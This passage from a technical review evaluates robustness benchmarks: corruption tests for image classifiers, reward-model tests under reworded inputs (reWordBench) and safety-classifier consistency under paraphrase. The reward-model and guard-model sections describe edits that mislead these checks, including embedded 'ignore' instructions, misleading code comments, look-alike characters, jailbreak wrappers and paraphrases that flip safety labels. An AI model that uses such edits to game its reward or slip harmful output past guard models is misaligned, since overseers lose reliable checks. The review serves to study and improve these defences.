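If a network averages 40% accuracy on snow patterns found by searching for ones that cause errors, and training on such snow would give 80%, it scores 50 for snow. The overall score is the mean over the six held-out families, so it is an average of worst cases. A photograph that the network misclassifies only under snow still counts as a success under the other five families.

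The main result concerns training against pixel noise that changes each pixel by a limited amount. Kang and colleagues trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with increasingly strong noise:

| Largest change per pixel in training | Original accuracy | Score on pixel noise | Mean held-out score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
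| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

The scores on pixel noise and on held-out corruptions both rose as the per-pixel limit used in training increased to 4. From 8 to 16, the pixel noise score rose by 6.5 points and the held-out score fell by 4.7. A developer who tested only on the kind of change used in training would choose 16, although 4 protects better against the other changes and is nine points more accurate on original images. Training against noise with a limit on its total size, rather than on each pixel, gave a higher held-out score of up to 50.7. Training on both kinds of noise raised this only to 50.9 and took twice the compute.

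Methods that help on average-case corruptions helped less here. ResNet-50's held-out score rose from 13.2 to 23.2 with AugMix and to 16.2 with Patch Gaussian. Training a larger network on about a billion images raised its score from 13.4 to 19.0. Kang and colleagues contrast this modest gain with the very large gains that more data brings on other robustness tests.

In a 2023 revision, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues replaced the score with plain accuracy, averaged over eight held-out families. They also ran a study with human participants to check that the changes left the objects recognizable. An ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% on original images to 1.6% on the held-out changes. A version trained against pixel noise scored 38.9% under pixel noise and 10.0% on the held-out changes. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer network with no such training, scored 0.0% under pixel noise but 19.2%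 on the held-out changes. The best network in their main comparison, a large DINOv2 model, reached only 27.7%, so it was still far from reliable when someone could search for failures.

### Web-scale training data

The rule against training on test corruptions assumes that developers know what is in their training data. This was realistic for ImageNet, but many later models learned from hundreds of millions or billions of images collected from the web. Those images include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so a developer who adds no corruptions may still train on most of the corruption types in ImageNet-C.

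In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms. They easily found similar images for all four groups of corruptions. They concluded that good results on ImageNet-C no longer show whether a web-trained model can handle new distortions or was trained on similar ones.

Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six highly artificial distortions at five intensities:

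- A mosaic replaces each tile of the photograph with a small picture of similar colour.
- A glitch effect displaces parts of the image and its colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraw the image as short coloured strokes.
- Geometric shapes cover much of the image.
- Stickers cover it with patches of other photographs.
- A luminance checkerboard makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker.

The task is easier than ImageNet's, with 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "boat" instead of a thousand.

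Li and colleagues computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the mean and spread of two image collections' features, to show that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. The distance to LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports their claim, but FID compares whole collections, so it can miss a small number of similar images. In Mintun and colleagues' mixture experiment, such a distance grew steadily while a small share of similar training images kept the error low. Likewise, a few thousand glitched pictures in a collection of billions would hardly affect the FID but might be enough for a model to learn the effect. A search for the LAION images nearest to each distortion would be stronger evidence.

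Li and colleagues also point out that models are much less accurate on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. Difficulty is a weak sign of distance, because a distortion can be hard simply because it hides the object. The stickers, for example, cover about 92% of the object at the highest intensity. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the difficulty of their two sets. Li and colleagues instead trained a large network on the six distortions to check that the images can be classified at all. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. On stickers it rose from 24.6% to only 67.4%, so some of those images may not contain enough information for anyone to label them.

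| Model or observer | Original ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on LAION-C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EVA-G, the best model tested | 89.8% | 67.5% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet-21K | 85.5% | 47.1% |
| ViT-B/32, trained on LAION | 85.4% | 36.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o | not given | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not given | 50.2% |
| Best human participant | not given | 55.2% |
| Average human participant | not given | 47.0% |

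The two ViT-B networks are equally accurate on original photographs but almost 11 points apart on LAION-C. People saw each image for only 2.5 seconds, so their scores are not an upper limit. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are now old, and current models may do much better.

The choice of benchmark also affects the ranking. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.66. Tau is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, about 17% of pairs, or roughly 130 of 780, are therefore in opposite orders.

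### How much prior exposure explains

Finding training images that resemble the test images does not prove that they caused a good score. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this on CLIP, which learns from web images and their captions, by training it without the images that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's training images are. Performance did not fall significantly, and the models still generalized far better than comparable models trained on ImageNet.

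*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) excluded a broader set of images, training only on natural photographs and leaving out renditions such as drawings and paintings. Relative accuracy, corrected for other differences, stayed around 1.0 or higher on natural test images but dropped to about 0.4 on most sets of renditions. This suggests that training on some examples of the general style matters a great deal, even if none closely match the test images. Mintun and colleagues similarly found that networks generalize much better between similar transformations than between dissimilar ones. However, the 2024 experiment tested artistic style, so it gives only indirect evidence about noise and blur.

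Models can also do poorly on corruptions they saw in training. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a CLIP model without adaptation averaged 25.7% on ImageNet-C, with 55.0% under brightness changes and 13.0% under Gaussian noise. ImageNet-C can therefore still expose weaknesses in web-trained models, because a low score indicates a weakness whether or not the model has seen such images, although high scores have become difficult to interpret.

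### Current practice

For networks trained on ImageNet alone, the older benchmarks still work as held-out tests. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports results on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-3DCC. The 12 corruptions in ImageNet-3DCC use three-dimensional information about the scene to imitate real-world distortions. Testing on several benchmarks makes it easier to see whether a method helps with only one type of corruption.

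Broader benchmarks for vision-language models give up the claim that the corruptions are new. Saxena and colleagues reuse many ImageNet-C types in their 133 alterations and add others, such as watermarks and text laid over the image. They also report each fall in accuracy as a share of what the image contributes:

relative corruption error = (accuracy on original images − accuracy on altered images) / (accuracy on original images − accuracy without images)

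Qwen3-VL-8B answers 42.0% of the MMBench questions correctly with no image. Its worst drop in accuracy, from 90.2% to 60.0%, therefore removes 63% of the benefit of seeing the picture. Plain accuracy would make the loss look smaller, because the model can answer many of the questions from the text.

Their results also suggest that people cannot judge by eye how hard a corruption will be for a model. Averaged over nine models, the mildest frosted-glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while the strongest darkening lowered it by only 1.6. Distances based on a network's features, like those of Mintun and colleagues, are therefore a better starting point than judging by eye, although the brightness results show that they can fail too.

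When developers do not disclose their training data, outsiders cannot compute any such distance. They can build new corruptions and keep them private, but similar pictures may already be online. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on their public benchmark, LAION-C, but anyone can download its images and code, and later web collections may include them. Evaluators should at least report whether a model's training data predates the benchmark's release.

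## Reward models given reworded inputs

Training an image classifier on one kind of change sometimes helps with others. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same holds for text, using reward models trained on paraphrases and inputs with typos, odd formatting and misleading comments. Their main measure is how far accuracy drops when they transform the inputs, and this drop can shrink even when a model gets worse.

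### Scoring answers and ranking them

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and computes a score r(x, y), an estimate of how good people would find the response. Developers train language models to write responses that score highly. They also use reward models in best-of-n sampling, where a language model writes n responses and the user receives the one with the highest score. Both uses search for high scores, so they tend to find responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. An error that would be harmless in an ordinary classifier can therefore spread to the language model.

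With two responses to the same prompt, a reward model becomes a classifier that picks the better one. If people prefer response y₁ to response y₂, the model is right when

r(x, y₁) > r(x, y₂)

and guessing gives 50%. Some reward models skip the scores, read both responses and name the better one directly.

RewardBench, a standard test, has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Its four categories are Chat, Chat Hard (conversations with subtler differences), Safety (refusing when appropriate) and Reasoning (maths and code). By the end of 2024, the best models scored 95% or more.

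### The 28 transformations

Wu and colleagues built reWordBench by transforming these pairs in 28 ways:

| Group | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled (fixed templates) | 9 | Put ten quotation marks on each side of every text; place the better response above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it |
| Naturalistic (realistic noise) | 10 | Have a language model paraphrase every text; delete one letter from 30% of the words |
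| Domain-specific | 9 | Swap the formats of the right and wrong answers in maths; add "# bad" to each line of the correct code and "# good" to each line of the incorrect code |

Ideally, a reward model would give a text and its reworded copy the same score. Wu and colleagues mainly test whether the model still ranks the better of two responses higher, because few edits leave quality exactly unchanged. A response wrapped in twenty quotation marks means the same but looks worse, so a slightly lower score would be fair. If both responses are wrapped this way, the better one should still score higher.

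Their measure is the drop in ranking accuracy:

drop = original accuracy − accuracy on transformed pairs

Wu and colleagues average the drop in accuracy over all transformed pairs, leaving out pairs to which a transformation doesn't apply. As with any drop in accuracy, it can be zero even when many rankings have changed. It also doesn't measure changes in scores that leave the rankings the same. Wu and colleagues found large changes in scores even under some transformations that barely affected accuracy, and warn that these could destabilize training.

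### Results for the leading models

Wu and colleagues tested ten leading open reward models from December 2024. The table gives accuracy before and after some of the transformations for four of them:

| Transformation | Skywork-Reward 8B | InternLM2 20B | QRM 8B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quotation marks | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% | 71% → 74% | 95% → 95% |
| Better response above the prompt | 91% → 82% | 92% → 83% | 71% → 68% | 95% → 81% |
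| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 75% → 65% | 92% → 82% |
| Deleted letters | 91% → 88% | 88% → 82% | 75% → 80% | 92% → 90% |
| Look-alike characters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 75% → 55% | 92% → 59% |
| Swapped maths formats | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 55% → 53% | 97% → 83% |
| "# bad" on correct code, "# good" on incorrect | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 70% → 18% | 99% → 42% |
| "# bad" on both | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% | 70% → 91% | 99% → 99% |

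In RewardBench's maths pairs, every correct answer appears in a LaTeX box and every wrong one follows the heading "# Answer", so a model could rank all the pairs correctly from the format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, Skywork-Reward's accuracy fell from just above 95% to 73%, so it must have changed from right to wrong on more than a fifth of the pairs. InternLM2 was unaffected, so the pairs can still be ranked from their content.

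The two code tests separate the effect of adding comments from the effect of their content. Skywork-Reward's accuracy stays at 93% when both programs have the comment "# bad", but falls to 22% when the comments favour the wrong program. Eight of the ten models score below 50% with the misleading comments.

Larger models are not reliably more robust. The accuracy of Self-taught-evaluator, a 70-billion-parameter model, fell from 91% to 8% when a jailbreak prompt (text meant to talk a model out of its safety rules) surrounded harmful requests. Skywork-Critic, a model of the same size, fell only from 92% to 89% on the same test. Among the seven models that compute scores, the one with the highest accuracy on the original inputs loses first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

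### What the average hides

The published average gives each transformed pair the same weight. The quotation-mark edit applies to all of RewardBench, while the misleading-comment edit applies only to its Python problems, so the mildest edit in the table affects the average far more than one of the most damaging.

Weighting the 28 transformations equally causes a different problem. QRM's average drop is only about 2 points, from 73% to 71%, because losses of about 50 points on each of two code transformations are averaged with a mean gain of 1.5 points on the other 26. Skywork-Reward's average drop is 13 points, from about 91.5% to 78.6%. QRM looks about six times as robust by average drop, but it started with lower accuracy, and Skywork-Reward still ranks more of the transformed pairs correctly.

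Neither average measures worst-case accuracy, the share of problems a model gets right under every transformation that applies to them. Skywork-Reward scores 15% on Python problems when the correct and incorrect programs each have the other appended as dead code, so its worst-case accuracy on these problems is at most 15%.

### Doubtful transformations

For a pair of responses, a transformation preserves the label if the better response stays better. This is safest for edits that treat both responses alike and leave their words intact. Several of the 28 fall short of that:

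- **Translation and speech.** Translating "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" into Spanish and back five times produced "It names two animal species that live in the ocean", which is no longer a request. Converting "Dolphin and shark" to audio and back produced "Dolphin in Shark".
- **Deleted words.** Removing one random word from each text can reverse a sentence if the word is "not".
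- **Ciphers.** Two transformations shift every letter of the prompt along the alphabet. The label survives, but a model that fails may be unable to decode the prompt, which is a lack of skill rather than oversensitivity to wording. In the published example of the two-letter shift, the explanation also wrongly gives the shift as 13 letters.
- **Misleading comments.** The programs still run as before. A reader who judges code partly by its comments could nevertheless mark down a correct program labelled "bad" on every line.

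Paraphrases are the most important doubtful case, because Wu and colleagues also train on them. Skywork-Reward loses 16 points to fluent paraphrases but only 3 to deleted letters, and Skywork-Critic loses 10 to paraphrases and 2 to deleted letters. The models may depend on particular phrases, but the paraphrasing model, Llama-3-70B-instruct, may also make the two responses closer in quality by tidying up the worse one or blurring a detail that made the other better. Wu and colleagues checked small samples by hand and found them reasonable, but they give no error rate. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, that paraphrasing can unintentionally change the content that determines quality.

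### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then trained three reward models of their own, starting from the same Llama 3 model. The training data was HelpSteer2, a set of open-ended conversations with human ratings. For each response y with rating s, Llama-3-70B-instruct wrote a paraphrase y′. The standard model learned only from the originals. The other two minimized

augmentation: (r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, y′) − s)²

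consistency penalty: (r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

with α = 10 in the main experiment. This weight strongly favours agreement. Suppose the human rating is 4. A model that gives both versions a 3 has an augmentation loss of 2 and a penalty loss of 1. A model that gives the original a 4 and the paraphrase a 3 has losses of 1 and 10. Augmentation favours the second model, which is right once, and the penalty favours the first, which is consistently wrong.

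The last two columns give the drop on paraphrases separately from the drop on all other transformations:

| Category | Training | Original accuracy | Transformed accuracy | Drop | Drop, others | Drop, paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 | 15.9 | 5.0 |
| Chat | Augmentation | 93.0% | 80.8% | 12.2 | 12.7 | 3.1 |
| Chat | Penalty | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
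| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 | 17.1 | 6.6 |
| Chat Hard | Augmentation | 67.5% | 54.6% | 12.9 | 13.3 | 6.8 |
| Chat Hard | Penalty | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 | 8.9 | 6.4 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 | 9.1 | 11.8 |
| Safety | Augmentation | 79.8% | 72.6% | 7.2 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
| Safety | Penalty | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 | 21.9 | 4.9 |
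| Reasoning | Augmentation | 85.2% | 67.0% | 18.2 | 19.3 | 4.9 |
| Reasoning | Penalty | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 | 16.6 | 5.5 |

The penalty reduced the drop on other transformations in every category, although training included none of them. Unlike Mintun and colleagues, who measured similarity for image corruptions, Wu and colleagues did not measure how similar those transformations are to paraphrases, so it is hard to say how far the benefit would extend.

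The results on paraphrases themselves are much less consistent. In Chat Hard, the penalty barely changed the accuracy drop on paraphrases (6.6 to 6.4 points) but nearly halved the drop on the other transformations (17.1 to 8.9). Subtracting the drops from original accuracy gives about 64% on paraphrased Chat Hard pairs for the standard model and 60% for the penalized one. Training on paraphrases thus made the model less accurate on paraphrases in this category, but about four points more accurate on the other transformations.

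Faulty labels could explain part of this. If paraphrasing removes the subtle difference between two responses, making the model more consistent will not recover it. The penalty may also have taught the model to ignore small differences that matter. That would lower accuracy on the original pairs too, and it did fall here. The Reasoning figures for paraphrases are harder to interpret, because Wu and colleagues list paraphrasing as not applied to maths and code, which make up that category.

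### A smaller drop with lower accuracy

Safety is the clearest example of how the drop can mislead. On this benchmark, the penalty made the model worse at judging safety on both original inputs, where accuracy fell from 84.6% to 78.9%, and transformed inputs, where it fell from 75.3% to 73.1%. The drop shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points only because original accuracy fell further.

If A and T are the standard model's original and transformed accuracy, and A′ and T′ are the penalized model's, then

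reduction in the drop = (A − A′) + (T′ − T)

The first term is accuracy lost on the original pairs, and the second is accuracy gained on the transformed ones. Applied to the table, this gives (in percentage points, with small differences due to rounding):

| Category | Reduction in the drop | From lower original accuracy | From higher transformed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 7.4 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
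| Chat Hard | 7.8 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Safety | 3.5 | 5.7 | −2.2 |
| Reasoning | 4.9 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

Wu and colleagues write that their model roughly halves the drop in accuracy on Chat Hard. That is correct, but about half of the improvement comes from the model's lower accuracy before the transformation. A reward model that picks at random scores 50% before and after any transformation, so its drop is zero.

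Wu and colleagues report accuracy on both the original and the transformed pairs, since a robust model can still be poor. They treat transformed accuracy as the better guide to quality, because a model could do well on the original pairs by memorizing them. That is a good reason to distrust the original scores of leading models, whose developers may have tuned them to RewardBench, but a weaker reason to dismiss the losses here, since all three models learned from HelpSteer2. Wu and colleagues suggest that Safety did not benefit because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples, but it has no explicit maths or code examples either, yet Reasoning improved.

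In other cases a smaller drop does reflect a real gain. The next table shows the effect of the penalty weight α when the better response appears above the prompt with an instruction to ignore it:

| α | Original accuracy | Transformed accuracy | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 85.5% | 28.2% | 57.3 |
| 1 | 82.4% | 37.0% | 45.5 |
| 3 | 80.8% | 59.5% | 21.3 |
| 5 | 83.3% | 57.1% | 26.2 |
| 10 | 82.6% | 65.8% | 16.9 |
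| 20 | 80.2% | 72.0% | 8.1 |

From α = 0 to α = 20, the drop shrinks by 49 points, 44 of which come from higher transformed accuracy. Readers can't distinguish this success from the Safety result by the drop alone, so evaluators should always report both accuracies with it.

### Later results on the benchmark

Srivastava and colleagues tested new models on the benchmark. They had to rebuild it from its description because Wu and colleagues had not released their data. They used different paraphrasing and speech software, and reported results for 23 transformations. They compared plain training with two kinds of augmentation. RRM, an earlier method, adds responses written for other prompts. Their own method, Crome, has a language model rewrite responses to be better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy. Crome also pairs two responses with an unrelated question and labels them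 as tied, because neither answers it.

| Type of reward model | Training | Original accuracy | Transformed accuracy | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names the better response | Plain | 81.2% | 60.0% | 21.3 |
| Names the better response | RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 17.9 |
| Names the better response | Crome | 87.8% | 72.7% | 15.1 |
| Scores each response | Plain | 79.1% | 61.5% | 17.7 |
| Scores each response | RRM | 83.5% | 65.7% | 17.8 |
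| Scores each response | Crome | 85.5% | 69.8% | 15.7 |

For models that score each response, RRM raises transformed accuracy by four points but leaves the drop from original accuracy unchanged. The drop doesn't show this improvement, which is the reverse of the Safety result. The drops are approximate because original accuracy is an average over RewardBench's four categories, while transformed accuracy is an average over transformations.

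Crome has the highest score on both accuracies, although it wasn't trained on any of the benchmark's edits. But on held-out pairs from its own training source, it scores 74.0%, slightly below plain training for both types of model. A developer who tested only on data like the training data would have seen no reason to choose it.

### Loss of confidence

A ranking can stay correct while the model becomes much less sure of it. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, therefore measure the confidence

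σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ converts the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If an edit lowers this probability from 95% to 60%, ranking accuracy doesn't change, but the average confidence falls. For each edit, they divide the mean fall in confidence across pairs by its standard deviation, which gives an effect size. They then randomly reverse the signs of the individual changes many times, to see how often chance alone would produce so large a fall.

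Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models with ten edits, several of which are also in reWordBench. By their count, 21 of the models failed on chat questions. Replacing words in the responses with synonyms and translating the responses had the largest effects, and the models were much less affected on maths and code. Here too, the labels may no longer be correct, because they describe these two edits as altering the "semantic core" of a response.

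Paraphrases lowered the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 by 15 points in the earlier reWordBench benchmark, but none of the ten edits significantly reduced its confidence on chat. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the model's effect sizes reached 0.19, larger than some that were significant for other models. A model that is 50% confident about every pair also can't lose confidence, so this measure shares the main weakness of the accuracy drop.

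*RMGAP* (2026) tests 24 model configurations on prompts with four responses each, and reports accuracy separately from how stable the ranking of the responses is when the prompt is paraphrased. A model can pick the right response every time and still reorder the other three. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, 2026), the successor to the original RewardBench, uses new human prompts instead of prompts from existing tests. This should reduce the advantage of models tuned to familiar examples, but new prompts alone don't test whether a ranking stays the same when a prompt is reworded.

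### Effects on language models

In practice, a reward model should lead to better responses. To test this, Wu and colleagues had a language model write 64 responses to each prompt, and the penalized and standard reward models each chose one. They also trained language models on the chosen responses. Another language model then judged which reward model had led to the better response. The penalized model won up to 59% of these comparisons.

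The evidence for this advantage is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Language models often favour longer responses, so Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on pairs of nearly equal length:

| Setting | Penalized model's wins, Llama judge | Penalized model's wins, Qwen judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 64, RewardBench prompts | 58% | 50% |
| Best of 64, UltraFeedback prompts | 57% | 54% |
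| Language model trained on chosen responses | 52% | 47% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that their model still does better overall. But each figure comes from only 100 to 250 comparisons and has a standard error of 3 to 5 points, so the Qwen results are compatible with no advantage. The Llama judge is also the model that generated the training paraphrases, so it may favour the kind of response that training on those paraphrases led the reward model to prefer.

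Srivastava and colleagues report a larger effect. When each model chose from 32 responses, Crome's choice won 45% of comparisons with the plain model's choice, lost 22% and tied the rest. Crome is also more accurate on untransformed pairs, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from invariance and how much from better judgement.

Zang and colleagues come closer to isolating robustness. They used each of ten reward models, five with small losses of confidence and five with large ones, to train one language model on ordinary prompts and another on perturbed prompts. The greater a reward model's loss of confidence, the less often the language model trained on perturbed prompts beat the one trained on ordinary prompts, with a rank correlation of −0.881. Choosing reward models from the two extremes tends to inflate such a correlation. The comparison is also relative, like the accuracy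 drop, so a poor reward model would do well on it if the two language models trained with it were equally bad.

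## Safety classifiers given paraphrased responses

A guard model is a classifier that checks a language model's response before the user sees it. It reads the prompt and the response and computes a score p, its estimate of the probability that the response is safe. It outputs "safe" if p is at least 0.5 and "unsafe" otherwise.

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested whether paraphrasing a response changes whether a guard model labels it safe or unsafe. One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, so it labelled the second refusal unsafe. They then trained guard models to score paraphrases alike, and report that the models became more consistent and more accurate. The training reduced label changes among responses labelled unsafe, but for five of the six models it increased them among responses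 labelled safe, which were far more numerous.

### Flips by confidence

The six models are Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma, each in two sizes. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for studying hate speech. It also paraphrased each answer and discarded paraphrases that it judged to differ in meaning.

The flip rate here is the share of original responses for which at least one paraphrase changes the label. Pinneri and Louizos report it separately for three ranges of the original response's score:

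| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

A single overall rate would hide this contrast if most responses are safe. With the responses split at 0.5 instead, 59.09% of those that Llama Guard 8B labels unsafe flip, and 0.54% of those it labels safe. If it labels a share u of all responses unsafe, then

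overall flip rate = 59.09% × u + 0.54% × (1 − u)

At u = 1%, the overall rate is 1.1%, which looks excellent even though the guard model changes its label for most of the responses it would block.

Pinneri and Louizos don't give the number of responses in each range, but the percentages limit what it could be. The smallest group that can produce 59.09% is 22 responses, of which 13 flip. The matching percentages for the other five models also fit small groups, of 11 to 59 responses. Each group could be a multiple of that size, but it would be quite a coincidence for all six percentages to fit such small numbers. Granite Guardian 8B's rate of 0.06% requires at least 1,500 confidently safe responses, because at least one must have flipped. If all the models scored the same responses, Llama Guard 8B probably labelled less than 2% of them unsafe.

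The striking rates for unsafe responses therefore probably come from very few cases. If 13 of 22 responses flipped, the 95% confidence interval for the flip rate is about 39% to 77%.

### Three training targets

The training uses no safety labels. For the n paraphrases of a response, with scores p₁ to pₙ, it minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂|

where p̂ is a common target computed from the scores themselves. Pinneri and Louizos compared three targets: the mean, the median and a "skew-aware" target of their own. The skew-aware method converts each score to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), finds the quartiles Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃, and computes

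skewness = (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

When a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest (positive skewness), the target is a low percentile of the scores, such as the 25th. When a few score much lower, the target is a high percentile, such as the 75th. When the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is about the 40th percentile.

Suppose five paraphrases of a harmful response score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95. The mean is 0.52, so training towards it teaches the model to label all five safe, which removes the flips but makes every label wrong. The median is 0.30. The skewness is about 0.85, so the skew-aware target is the 25th percentile, 0.25.

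The next table gives average flip rates after training, and the change in accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human safety labels. The accuracy changes are percentages of each model's starting accuracy, not percentage points.

| Models | Target | Flips, confidently unsafe | Flips, ambiguous | Flips, confidently safe | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger | Mean | no value | 13.8% | 0.00% | −0.71% |
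| Larger | Median | no value | 30.6% | 0.03% | −0.60% |
| Larger | Skew-aware | 10.2% | 28.7% | 0.08% | +2.75% |
| Smaller | Mean | no value | 3.2% | no value | −1.29% |
| Smaller | Median | 6.7% | 12.0% | 0.05% | −1.46% |
| Smaller | Skew-aware | 7.3% | 31.7% | 0.44% | +2.36% |

The mean is the best target if flip rate is the only measure. Pinneri and Louizos explain that it appears to work by pushing scores upwards. In some models no response remained in the confidently unsafe range, which is why the table has no value there. A guard model that labels nearly everything safe rarely flips, much like the constant classifier described at the start, but it also misses harmful responses. The small fall in accuracy is a sign of this problem, which the flip rate doesn't show.

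Upward pressure can't be the only cause, because the smaller models also lack a value for the confidently safe range. The scores of at least one of them must have clustered in the middle. The training objective doesn't prevent this collapse, which Wang and colleagues also saw with a consistency penalty.

### A bias towards "unsafe"

The skew-aware target looks much better, since accuracy rises while flips fall. But its accuracy gain also comes with a bias, this time towards "unsafe". Pinneri and Louizos report accuracy and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. If F1 treats "safe" as the positive class, then

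safe responses labelled correctly = N × (1 − accuracy) × F1 / (2 × (1 − F1))

According to *SAFETY-J* (2024), the BeaverTails test set has N = 3,021 responses, 1,733 of them unsafe and 1,288 safe. These counts give both kinds of error:

| Guard model | Accuracy | Unsafe responses missed | Safe responses flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 72.5% → 74.6% | 45% → 39% | 4% → 7% |
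| Llama Guard 3 1B | 68.4% → 71.6% | 53% → 43% | 3% → 8% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 81.2% → 83.3% | 26% → 18% | 8% → 15% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 80.1% → 80.5% | 24% → 21% | 14% → 17% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 47.6% → 48.6% | 90% → 88% | 1% → 2% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 47.8% → 49.0% | 90% → 85% | 1% → 5% |

The assumption about F1 is probably correct, because if "unsafe" were the positive class, the untrained ShieldGemma 9B would have flagged 87% of the safe responses and only 73% of the unsafe ones.

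After training, all six models miss fewer unsafe responses but wrongly flag more safe ones. This raises accuracy on BeaverTails because 57% of its responses are unsafe and the models originally missed many of them. With the same error rates on traffic that is 99% safe, Llama Guard 8B's accuracy would fall from about 96% to 92.5%. Catching more harmful responses may be worth that loss, but a developer could also catch more by raising the original model's threshold above 0.5. Without comparing the trained models to the originals with a raised threshold, it is hard to attribute the accuracy gain to better recognition of meaning.

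ShieldGemma's accuracy remains below the 57% that a model would get by always answering "unsafe". Some of the errors may come from differences in how ShieldGemma and BeaverTails define harm. *CourtGuard* (2026) points out that BeaverTails has broad and subjective categories, including controversial politics.

### Fewer flips per range, more flips in total

Pinneri and Louizos report that their method reduces variability across paraphrases by about 58%. That figure matches the average fall in a flip rate that weights the three score ranges equally, so a range with perhaps a dozen responses counts as much as one with 1,500.

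The paper's appendix shows how misleading this can be. Temperature scaling, a standard way to make a classifier less overconfident, divides every score's log-odds by a constant. The paper used a constant of 5 for ShieldGemma, which changes a score of 0.10 to 0.39 and a score of 0.90 to 0.61. No score crosses 0.5, so no label changes. Yet ShieldGemma 9B's average flip rate fell from 29.8% to 1.1%, because many stable responses moved into the ambiguous range and lowered the average.

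Splitting the responses at 0.5 avoids this problem:

| Guard model | Flips, labelled unsafe | Flips, labelled safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.54% → 1.59% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.29% → 2.90% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.48% → 2.33% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.28% → 3.63% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.09% → 1.78% |
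| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.84% → 3.56% |

Only Granite Guardian 2B improves in both columns. For Llama Guard 8B, the total number of flips rises if the model labels fewer than about 10% of responses unsafe. The break-even points for the other four models lie between about 3% and 8%. If the group sizes inferred earlier are right, all five models are below these points, so the training probably increased the total number of flips. The training could still be worthwhile, because letting a reworded harmful response through is usually worse than blocking a harmless one.

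### Held-out writing styles

The training paraphrases were in ordinary prose. To see whether the benefit carries over to other styles, Pinneri and Louizos rewrote responses in four that training had not included: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate talk.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
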